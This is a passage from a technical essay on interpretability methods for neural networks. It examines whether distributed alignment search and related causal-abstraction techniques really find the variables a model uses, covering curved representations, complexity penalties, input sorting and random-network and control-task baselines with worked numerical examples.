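They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a path through ordinary outputs and searching for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, these states followed the natural curve fairly well (R² of 0.75 to 0.78, against 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line). For ages, they followed it less closely (0.47 against 0.24). *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with straight lines when a model's predictions follow a bell curve. Moving the hidden state in a straight line from one that gives a mean of 300 towards one that gives a mean of 700 made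 the bell curve too wide by the time its mean reached 500.

This is good causal evidence that a language model's behaviour depends on curved sets of states, but it is weaker evidence against linear alignment maps than it may seem. A circle lies in a flat plane, and a rotation map can swap the whole plane. The swapped values come from a real run, so they already lie on the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues also reduced the hidden states to 64 linear dimensions before fitting any curve. Their results are evidence against maps that give a weekday a single coordinate. They worked at layer 28 of 32, which is so close to the output that the shape of the states should match the shape of the outputs to some extent anyway.

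A non-linear map is needed when two variables share a subspace and no choice of axes separates them, as in the onion code. The closest example in a language model comes from another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, in which the prompt is a random walk over a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words. The hidden states form a bowl-shaped sheet. Moving along one of the sheet's two curved coordinates changed the model's horizontal position on the grid and barely affected the vertical one. But they compared this only with straight-line steering, and nobody seems to have checked whether a trained rotation would separate the two coordinates just as well.

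Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the curves come from. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A table of such frequencies repeats the same pattern in every row, shifted by one place, and the principal components of any table like that are sine and cosine waves. Word vectors that summarise the table therefore place a month at angle θ of the year at

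$$(a_1\cos\theta,\ a_1\sin\theta,\ a_2\cos 2\theta,\ a_2\sin 2\theta,\ \dots)$$

where the first two terms trace a circle and the smaller later ones add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still recover the year from it by adding up enough of the waves, so a curved code can be perfectly readable by linear means.

Karkada and colleagues found these shapes, such as a circle of months, even in simple word embeddings, which are trained only on which words occur together. Those embeddings do no calendar arithmetic, so finding the circle in a language model is no evidence that the model calculates with it.

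### Charging for complexity

One could penalize complicated maps instead of banning them. The earlier debate about powerful probes produced two ways of weighing accuracy against complexity. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as the only criterion.

A probe judged only on accuracy measures what is in the sentence, since the hidden states contain as much information about the task as the sentence does. If only simplicity counts, the best representation for labelling nouns and verbs is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the word. It beats BERT's hidden states because a word's identity settles most cases and a very simple probe can't exploit much else.

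Pimentel and colleagues suggested plotting each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keeping every probe that no other probe beats on both. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, up to a chosen limit on complexity, is the representation's score. The results were still odd on easy labelling tasks, where context-free word vectors did about as well as BERT or better. On full sentence parsing, models that use context did much better than those vectors.

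Also in 2020, Voita and Titov proposed description length, which measures accuracy and complexity together in bits. It is the number of bits needed to send the probe plus the corrections to its mistakes. A complicated probe is worth having only if it saves more bits in corrections than it takes to send.

The same sum is easy to do for alignment maps. Take a true-or-false task and two imaginary results. A rotation of 16 neurons, which has 120 adjustable numbers, reaches an IIA of 0.75. A reversible network with 5,600 adjustable numbers reaches 0.99. If a share *e* of the swaps goes wrong, corrections cost

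$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits per swap, which is 0.811 for the rotation and 0.081 for the reversible network. The total then depends on how many swaps there are and how precisely one writes down the map:

| Swaps | Bits per number | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32 | 85,000 | 187,000 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 82,000 | 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 815,000 | 260,000 |

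The rotation wins in the first row and loses in the other two, although neither the maps nor the network changed. The number of swaps is the more awkward choice, because generating another million takes almost no effort. With enough swaps, the more accurate map always wins, however large it is.

Pimentel and colleagues make a related objection to description length. It depends on a prior, an advance judgement about which probes are simple, and one can always pick a prior that favours a particular probe. They therefore also measured complexity by how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels, which needs no prior. But this measure doesn't determine how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its ability to memorise. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do this for alignment maps either.

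Even an agreed penalty on the complexity of maps would not settle whether a network uses a variable. The nine maps that made a carry add the wrong amount to a sum had the same form and size as the map for the real carry, so a penalty based on form or size would have treated all ten alike. A variable that the network does use can also need a long description, as in the small GRUs.

### Predicting what the network will do

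Geiger and colleagues are inclined to keep the definition of implementation permissive and put the restriction elsewhere. Under their definition, a translation first rewrites the network's variables as new ones without losing information. The algorithm must then be a constructive abstraction of the result, with each of the algorithm's variables corresponding to a separate group of the new variables. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which class of translations is allowed, such as all rotations or all invertible functions.

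They give an example of how odd a translation can be. A circuit for hierarchical equality computes the left equality, d₁, and also computes the final answer, d₂, directly from all four objects. It never works out whether the right pair match. But the answer is true exactly when the two equalities agree, so the right equality can be defined as

$$b_2 = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d_1=d_2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

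In the new variables (d₁, b₂), the circuit implements the algorithm with two equalities. Setting the left equality to true without changing the right one requires holding d₁ at 1 and giving d₂ a new rule, so that it depends only on the right pair. The intervention itself then makes the circuit compute something it had never computed.

Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation because it offers everything a causal explanation is supposed to offer. Someone with the translation can set each variable separately and get the predicted output. If the aim is only to explain one fixed behaviour of one network at one moment, they find it "hard to imagine how we could demand more".

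But people usually want more than that. They have tested a few inputs and want to know how the network handles others, or what it will do after further training. Most tasks also have no sharp boundary. Suppose a child can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child judges whether the items in each pair match and then compares the two judgements, the same method should work with arrows that point up or down. A translation that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect this, so it explains little.

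They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that good alignments help with prediction. In that study, variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

The strictness of this criterion depends on what the alignment has to predict. False alignments can pass if they only have to keep a high IIA on new swaps. Testing on new names exposed the false alignment in an untrained language model, but the map that tied sentiment to food and entertainment also worked on words that were not used to fit it.

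Another test is whether the map predicts the network's unaided answers, but only the network's mistakes are informative, because every correct algorithm predicts the right answers. Suppose that the carry coordinates indicate "no carry" for a sum that has one. The model's answer should be 10 too low if it relies on those coordinates and unaffected if it does not. Even an answer that is 10 too low would not prove that the model uses them, because they might merely reflect an error it made elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B also makes very few mistakes on the benchmark's sums, so a researcher would need harder ones.

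### Sorting inputs by where an alignment holds

Requiring generalisation can also rule out a true account, because a network may use a variable on some inputs and do something else on the rest. When IIA is middling, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs responsible. They connect two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

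The clearest example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate "(p and q) or r". DAS found a site in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. But nearly all the inputs in the well-behaved group had "p and q" false, which makes the answer equal to r, so the site held only r.

The score fits this reading. If the site holds r, a swap fails only when r is false in the source and "p and q" differs between the two inputs. If each variable is true half the time, this happens in ½ × 2 × ¾ × ¼, or about 19 percent, of random pairs, so IIA should be around 0.81. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on "p and q" and recovered the rest of the formula.

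They also applied the method to an earlier finding about how Gemma-2-2B recalls who did what from a list of ten short statements. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the position of the relevant statement. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last, but not for the six in between. A classifier using the model's own features could pick out new inputs on which IIA was 98 percent.

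However, a high score within a group may not show that a map has isolated the variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, a map for the language spoken in a city scored only 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so coordinates with no effect would pass this test. Li and colleagues conclude that the map had collapsed the variable instead of isolating it.

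Sorting inputs would not reveal the false carries either. Those maps worked on nearly all swaps, so most inputs would probably end up in one large group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the task and hypothesis the researcher starts with, and they have tried it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

### Rules from linguistics

Constraints might also come from existing knowledge of a task. Salhan and Voudouris argue in a 2025 position paper, *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that linguists have many suitable rules. The two propose treating such a rule as a hypothesis about the network's causal structure, restricting alignment maps to subspaces consistent with the rule, testing whether the subspace is necessary and sufficient, and measuring how localised it is.

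One of their examples comes from Turkish, where an "n" before a "g" turns into "ŋ", the sound at the end of "sing". So *sen* plus *de* gives "sende", but *sen* plus *ge* gives "seŋge". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching it off for *sen* plus *ge* should produce "senge", and forcing it on for *sen* plus *de* should produce "seŋde". In another case, the inputs *kitap* plus *da* and *kitap* plus *ta* both produce "kitapta". The output should stay the same under either intervention, so the evidence would have to come from a change in an internal variable.

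These predictions are still untested. They are good predictions because linguists worked out the rule before anyone looked inside a network, and because the rule specifies forms that ordinary text would not contain. But this kind of theory restricts the choice of algorithm much more than the choice of map. It would exclude a rule that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, but not the carry, which is how most people would explain addition and for which a linear map found a convincing but false match. Theory could also exclude the algorithm that the network actually uses. Feucht and colleagues describe Llama as adding numbers by turning them into positions on circles, a method that a theory of schoolbook arithmetic would not have suggested.

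### Blocks that must not mix

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, assume that the researcher already knows which coordinates belong together. Each block of coordinates stands for one concept, and setting the whole block has the effect of setting the concept. They prove that such an alignment always survives invertible changes of coordinates within blocks, including nonlinear ones, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. Any other change breaks at least one possible alignment, though a particular alignment may still survive.

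Two bits are enough to illustrate the damage. Let x₁ and x₂ be separate blocks, and change to the coordinates

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\qquad y_2 = x_2$$

where ⊕ is XOR. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁. A plain instruction to hold a variable at 0 has become one that depends on the state of the network. Geiger and colleagues' odd circuit has the same structure, because its translation mixes the left equality with the answer.

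This suggests allowing a map any amount of nonlinearity within a block but no mixing between blocks. That restriction would permit curved codes for weekdays but exclude the map that joined the gender neuron to the direction for verb number, provided that the two belong to different blocks.

That proviso is hard to meet, since researchers use DAS because they don't know the blocks. Some methods can find blocks from data under strong assumptions, for instance that each block makes a separate contribution to the data. Zaghw and colleagues tried this on artificial data with small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts, then transferred edits of a concept from one autoencoder to four others. The error in those four was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the original autoencoder. They excluded six other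 autoencoders that could not reconstruct the data well enough, and they leave real neural networks to future work.

### Several algorithms in one tiny network

Even the narrowest class of maps may allow more than one algorithm to fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough for a computer to list almost every candidate explanation. Their maps assign groups of neurons to variables and ranges of activation to the values 0 and 1, without using rotations or reversible networks.

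One experiment tested two algorithms that compute XOR. The first checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The second checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accepts either. Both fitted the same network with an IIA of 1.00, and together they had 159 perfect mappings to it. The experimenters counted 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR, and tried only these two.

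Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates, or 45,543 in all.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

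The raw counts exaggerate the disagreement because the same algorithm found in two places counts as two incompatible explanations, when a network with spare neurons may just hold a value twice. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong mapping has few chances to fail. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the improvement levelled off after about four gates. These caveats don't change the main result that two different algorithms had perfect scores without a flexible map.

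Méloux and colleagues take seriously the option of giving up on uniqueness and accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask an easier question, which is whether two models work the same way, without having to identify how they work. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If the two models share an interpretation, each model's variants should resemble the other model about as much as they resemble the model they came from.

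One test used networks built to detect whether a list is a permutation, with six known algorithms and 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, the score averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

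A result like this could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but it wouldn't show which account of the small model is right. It also assumes linearity again, because Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's. A large GRU that gives each position its own subspace and a small one with an onion code might look unrelated on this measure, even if the rest of their computation is very similar.

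## Random networks and scrambled tasks as controls

Even when the maps are restricted, part of a particular score may still come from the map. One way to find out how much is to repeat the analysis on a case where the network can't be using the variable. If the score is high there too, a high score elsewhere is poor evidence that the network uses the variable.

Researchers use two kinds of control. A random-network control keeps the algorithm, the inputs and the map's training procedure, but replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. A control task keeps the trained network but fits the map to an arbitrary labelling or to a variable that nobody thinks the network uses.

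### Saliency maps and probes

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some saliency maps still looked plausible. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, an undated blog post that applies their approach to DAS, reports that Guided BackProp's maps stayed the same when the upper layers were random, because the method was in effect picking out edges in the image. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", regardless of how the classifier reached that answer.

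Control tasks come from work on probes. Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to give each word a fixed but random label and train a probe to predict these labels from the hidden states. The labels follow no rule, so the probe has to memorise them. Its selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a small probe tells nouns from verbs with 95 percent accuracy and predicts random labels with 65 percent accuracy. A larger probe reaches 97 percent on the real labels and 93 percent on the random ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 30 points for the small probe and 4 for the larger one. The larger probe's higher accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of how the network encodes parts of speech.

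### DAS on networks that have learned nothing

Geiger and colleagues ran a random-network control in the paper that introduced DAS. They used networks that performed at chance on a hierarchical equality task with 16 input numbers. Training a rotation did not raise IIA in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input. According to *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, IIA reached 0.64 when the hidden layer had about 4,096 neurons, 256 times the width of the input.

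They concluded that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The results from the narrow networks fit that conclusion, but the rise in the wide ones is evidence against it. A wide random layer contains more accidental directions, and DAS can find some that help. RevNets, which are more flexible maps, scored above 0.80 even on untrained networks with 16 neurons per layer. A low score on a random network therefore applies only to the width and kind of map tested.

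*Interpretability at Scale* studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to say "yes" only if an amount lay between two given prices, and it was right 85 percent of the time. An algorithm that checks the amount against each price reached an IIA of 0.86. Reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated, so the researchers added two baselines.

One control replaced the trained rotation with a random one, and IIA at a good site fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The random rotation's score is a sensible baseline, and it differs between algorithms. At the same site, it was about 0.60 for two algorithms that the researchers had rejected. But a random rotation is not fitted, so it can't show how high a fitted map would score when the network does not use the variable.

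The other baseline was a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, which almost never outputs "yes" or "no". With maps trained at its first layer, IIA ranged from 0 to 69 percent depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would score 66 percent. The best maps had learned to make the network output "yes" or "no" but not to choose between them, and the researchers could also make it output "dog" or "give".

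On this random network, IIA fell to zero in all their robustness checks, and also when they moved the map to another random network. They took this as decisive. The transfer between networks is weak evidence, though, because we shouldn't expect a rotation trained on one network to fit another with unrelated weights, even if both networks are trained. One robustness check changed the answers to "True" and "False". As with new names in the untrained Pythia model, training a map to make a random network output "yes" doesn't train it to make the network output "True". Adding irrelevant sentences before the question is a better check, because the answer words stay the same.

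The original DAS paper did not include a random version of its BERT experiment. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* supplies one, with the intervention at layer 9 and the layers numbered from 0 to 11. Its author randomised the network gradually from the top:

| Random weights in | Task score (F1) | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Readout | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Readout and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
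| Readout and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Readout and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Whole network | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The post counts this as a pass because IIA falls as the learned weights are removed, but the middle rows are less reassuring. With only the readout random, IIA was higher than the network's own score, so the rotation probably corrected some of the readout's errors. With layers 10 and 11 random as well, the task score was 0.333, which is what a network gets by giving the same answer to every question in a balanced yes-or-no set. Such a network isn't using the entailment variable, yet a rotation still reached an IIA of 0.70. The variable was present at layer 9, and the map could connect it to the output through the randomized layers.

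The last row is also odd because its IIA of 0.339 is below the 0.50 accuracy of a map that always forced the same answer. Either the post's IIA is also an F1 score, or the map's training failed. This makes it hard to say how well a properly trained rotation would do on a random BERT.

### Dogs, gifts and grammar

CausalGym uses a control task because DAS can fit arbitrary outputs. Arora and colleagues replaced the two answers in each task with "dog" and "give". Where the model should say "he", for example, the control asks for "dog", and where it should say "she", the control asks for "give". They defined selectivity as the effect on the real answers minus the effect on the control answers, both in log odds:

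| Model | DAS effect | Probe effect | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Pythia-160m | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| Pythia-1b | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had the largest raw effect in all nine model sizes. The probe overtook DAS in selectivity at 160 million parameters and stayed ahead in every larger model. From 1.4 billion parameters up, even the difference between class averages was more selective than DAS. The figures for Pythia-1b imply that at the sites where DAS had its largest effects, its effect on the control words averaged at least 7.4, which multiplies the odds of an irrelevant word by more than 1,600.

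This changes the ranking, but a small example shows why it doesn't follow that the probe's directions are better. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the log odds of "are" over "is" are three times its value. The second is 0 in every ordinary run, and the log odds of "dog" over "give" are four times its value. With a singular base and a plural source, the best directions are:

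| Method | Real task | Effect | Control task | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | (1, 0) | 6 | (1, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| DAS | (1, 0) | 6 | (1, 1)/√2 | 4 | 2 |

The probe learns only to separate singular from plural, so its direction is the same in both tasks. DAS trains again on the control task and finds the diagonal, along which a swap adds (1, 1) to the state and makes "dog" more likely. Both methods found the same correct direction on the real task, yet DAS has a third of the probe's selectivity. Selectivity measures what a method could have fitted, so low selectivity can lower our confidence in a direction that DAS finds, but it can't show that the direction is wrong.

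The probe's lead is also partly an artifact of the scoring. In Pythia-1b, its selectivity (4.24) is higher than its raw effect (3.66), which can happen only if its swaps sometimes shift the model toward the wrong control word. The choice of which answer becomes "dog" is arbitrary, and the benchmark takes the best region of the sentence in each layer, so the probe scores higher where that choice happened to favor it. If we counted such negative effects as zero, the probe's selectivity could not exceed 3.66, compared with at most 3.34 for DAS.

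The controls in CausalGym scramble only the output. The map still has to find the real variable, such as the gender of the subject, and then connect it to an unrelated pair of words. Hewitt and Liang scrambled the variable itself. The blog post on DAS does this too, by shuffling the labels for BERT or inventing random binary variables. Held-out IIA was 0.507 and 0.503, but any map would score near 0.50, however flexible, because random labels on new pairs can't be predicted. The training loss is more informative. It stayed at 680 for the shuffled labels and 2,373 for the random variables, compared with 77 for the real algorithm, so the rotation couldn't even memorise the random labels. Hewitt and Liang's control can be predicted on held-out sentences because the same words appear there with the same labels.

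A more demanding control pairs a real feature with a real but unrelated output, as Sutter and colleagues did when they made gender determine verb number. A map can pass this control on new data, so a failure would be informative. The carry maps that changed a sum by the wrong amount are the same kind of control.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

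A DAS study runs the same risk when it searches over layers and positions. Suppose a random network passes some threshold at 5 percent of sites. A search over seven layers and ten positions involves 70 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97 percent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system with no relevant mechanism. Its example is a BERT with random weights, run on 300 film reviews. Several components of the hidden states correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict the sentiment to some extent. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with. The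 100 percent IIA that Sutter and colleagues obtained on untrained language models is an extreme case, because no trained network can exceed it.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher has to state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to count errors. For DAS, the questions are interchange interventions, the allowed explanations are alignments between the algorithm and parts of the network's state, and each wrong output counts as one error, so the average error is 1 − IIA. Studies often report IIA as a single number, although it depends on a finite sample of input pairs and on a search with random starting points.

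To test such a number, one repeats the entire analysis on *B* versions of the network that lack the mechanism. Their scores form a null distribution, which is the range of results to expect if there is nothing to find. The usual formula for the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

If the trained network scores higher than all 20 random networks, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. With three random networks, *p* can't go below 0.25, so a comparison with only one or two is more an illustration than a test. When the paper applies such a test to probes, some findings disappear and the effects become much smaller.

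*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these checks as needing little compute, since several of them take at most one extra pass through the network. DAS needs much more, because it has to train a new map each time. In *Interpretability at Scale*, one alignment took about an hour and a half on a single graphics card, so 20 null versions would take about 30 hours for each site.

The paper also calls comparison with random networks a weak test, because two incompatible explanations can both beat every random network and fit the trained one equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues' XOR network, where two algorithms had perfect scores, shows how this can happen even with very simple maps. When the evidence supports several explanations equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

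### Replies to the sceptics

A defender of causal abstraction might say that a network does run a particular algorithm, and that the theory defines what running it means. The position paper accepts that this may be true but argues that finding the algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out. That seems right, and it makes the dispute over whether there is one true algorithm less urgent.

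Another reply is that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper objects that many of the fixes, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. Both positions have some merit. A different training loss removed most of the inflation in DAS's effects without any null distribution, but Tanyel and Ayvaz could detect the inflation only because they had compared DAS with whole-state patching.

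Potts (2025), who helped develop DAS, responds to broader doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post written in August 2025, four months before the dead-salmon paper. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and that they should be easier to understand than living things. Potts also asks critics to address specific claims instead of dismissing the field.

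This argument is a good answer to people who think that interpretability is impossible, but it gives no reason to trust a particular IIA. The controls are for testing individual claims. Full access to the weights also makes random-network controls possible, and biologists have nothing as convenient. Potts would also like the field to favour methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. Improving a model is a weak check on an explanation, because an edit can work through a dormant pathway, one the model does not normally use, as ROME's edits may.

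### What a random score can settle

A high score on a random network is strong evidence against the map, because it shows that the map can succeed without the variable, but it does not show that a trained network lacks the variable. When Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow a known algorithm, RevNet alignment maps matched the networks to that algorithm almost perfectly. That finding was correct, but a random-network control would probably have led researchers to dismiss it.

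A low score on a random network can also mislead, because a map can beat that score without finding a variable the trained model uses. Llama has directions that change the answer to a sum only because it has learned to add. A random Llama would probably have no such directions, so the map for the carry would fail there, as would the nine maps that make a carry add the wrong amount. All ten maps would therefore score much higher on the trained model than on the random one. The map that ties gender to verb number would probably pass this test for the same reason. Control tasks on the trained model work better here because they leave its steering directions in place.

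Part of the difficulty is that "random network" can mean several things:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and much of the input | The map can do the computation itself |
| Random layers between trained embeddings and trained output weights | Also how the network reads and writes words | The same, without having to learn a dictionary |
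| Random layers before the site | Trained steering directions | The map can steer without a learned variable |
| Random layers after the site | The learned variable | The map can connect it to layers that never used it |
| Early checkpoint | What the network has learned so far | Later training isn't needed for the score |

The usual control is a network with all weights random, which is too easy to beat on new names. Keeping the trained embeddings and output weights would make the comparison fairer. For testing a claim that the network uses a variable, randomising the layers after the site seems most relevant, because it keeps the variable but destroys its learned use. Randomising the layers before the site is better for detecting steering, though the trained layers then receive states unlike any they received in training. Makelov and colleagues used a milder version that randomised only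 one component, an MLP.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the hidden state at random. For DAS, this control is useful only if the later layers receive the rotated state. If the experimenter undoes the rotation before those layers, a rotation map can compensate for it and the score should not change.

Early checkpoints have the advantage of being real networks, but the result can depend on which step is chosen. The four-layer RevNet scored worse on Pythia-410M at step 1,000 than at initialisation, so using step 1,000 as the baseline would give a larger margin. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues found that DAS had some effect at every checkpoint they tried, including the untrained one.

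No fixed margin would work for every study, because the room for improvement varies. A more comparable number is the share of the available range that the map covers:

$$\frac{\text{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

For Alpaca, the ceiling is its task accuracy of 0.85. The algorithm that checks both prices covers (0.83 − 0.53)/(0.85 − 0.53), or 94 percent, of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. One of the rejected algorithms, which uses the midpoint between the prices, peaked at 0.70 against a baseline of 0.60, so it covers about 40 percent. With enough repetitions, that improvement would probably be statistically significant too, so beating the baseline can't be sufficient for accepting an algorithm.

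The baseline must also go through the same selection as the real result. If a study reports the best of ten runs and the best layer, each null version needs ten runs and a search over the layers. For control tasks, the fairest comparison is with the best arbitrary variable that the same search can fit. The true and false carry maps scored about equally well, so the margin for the carry is close to zero by that standard.
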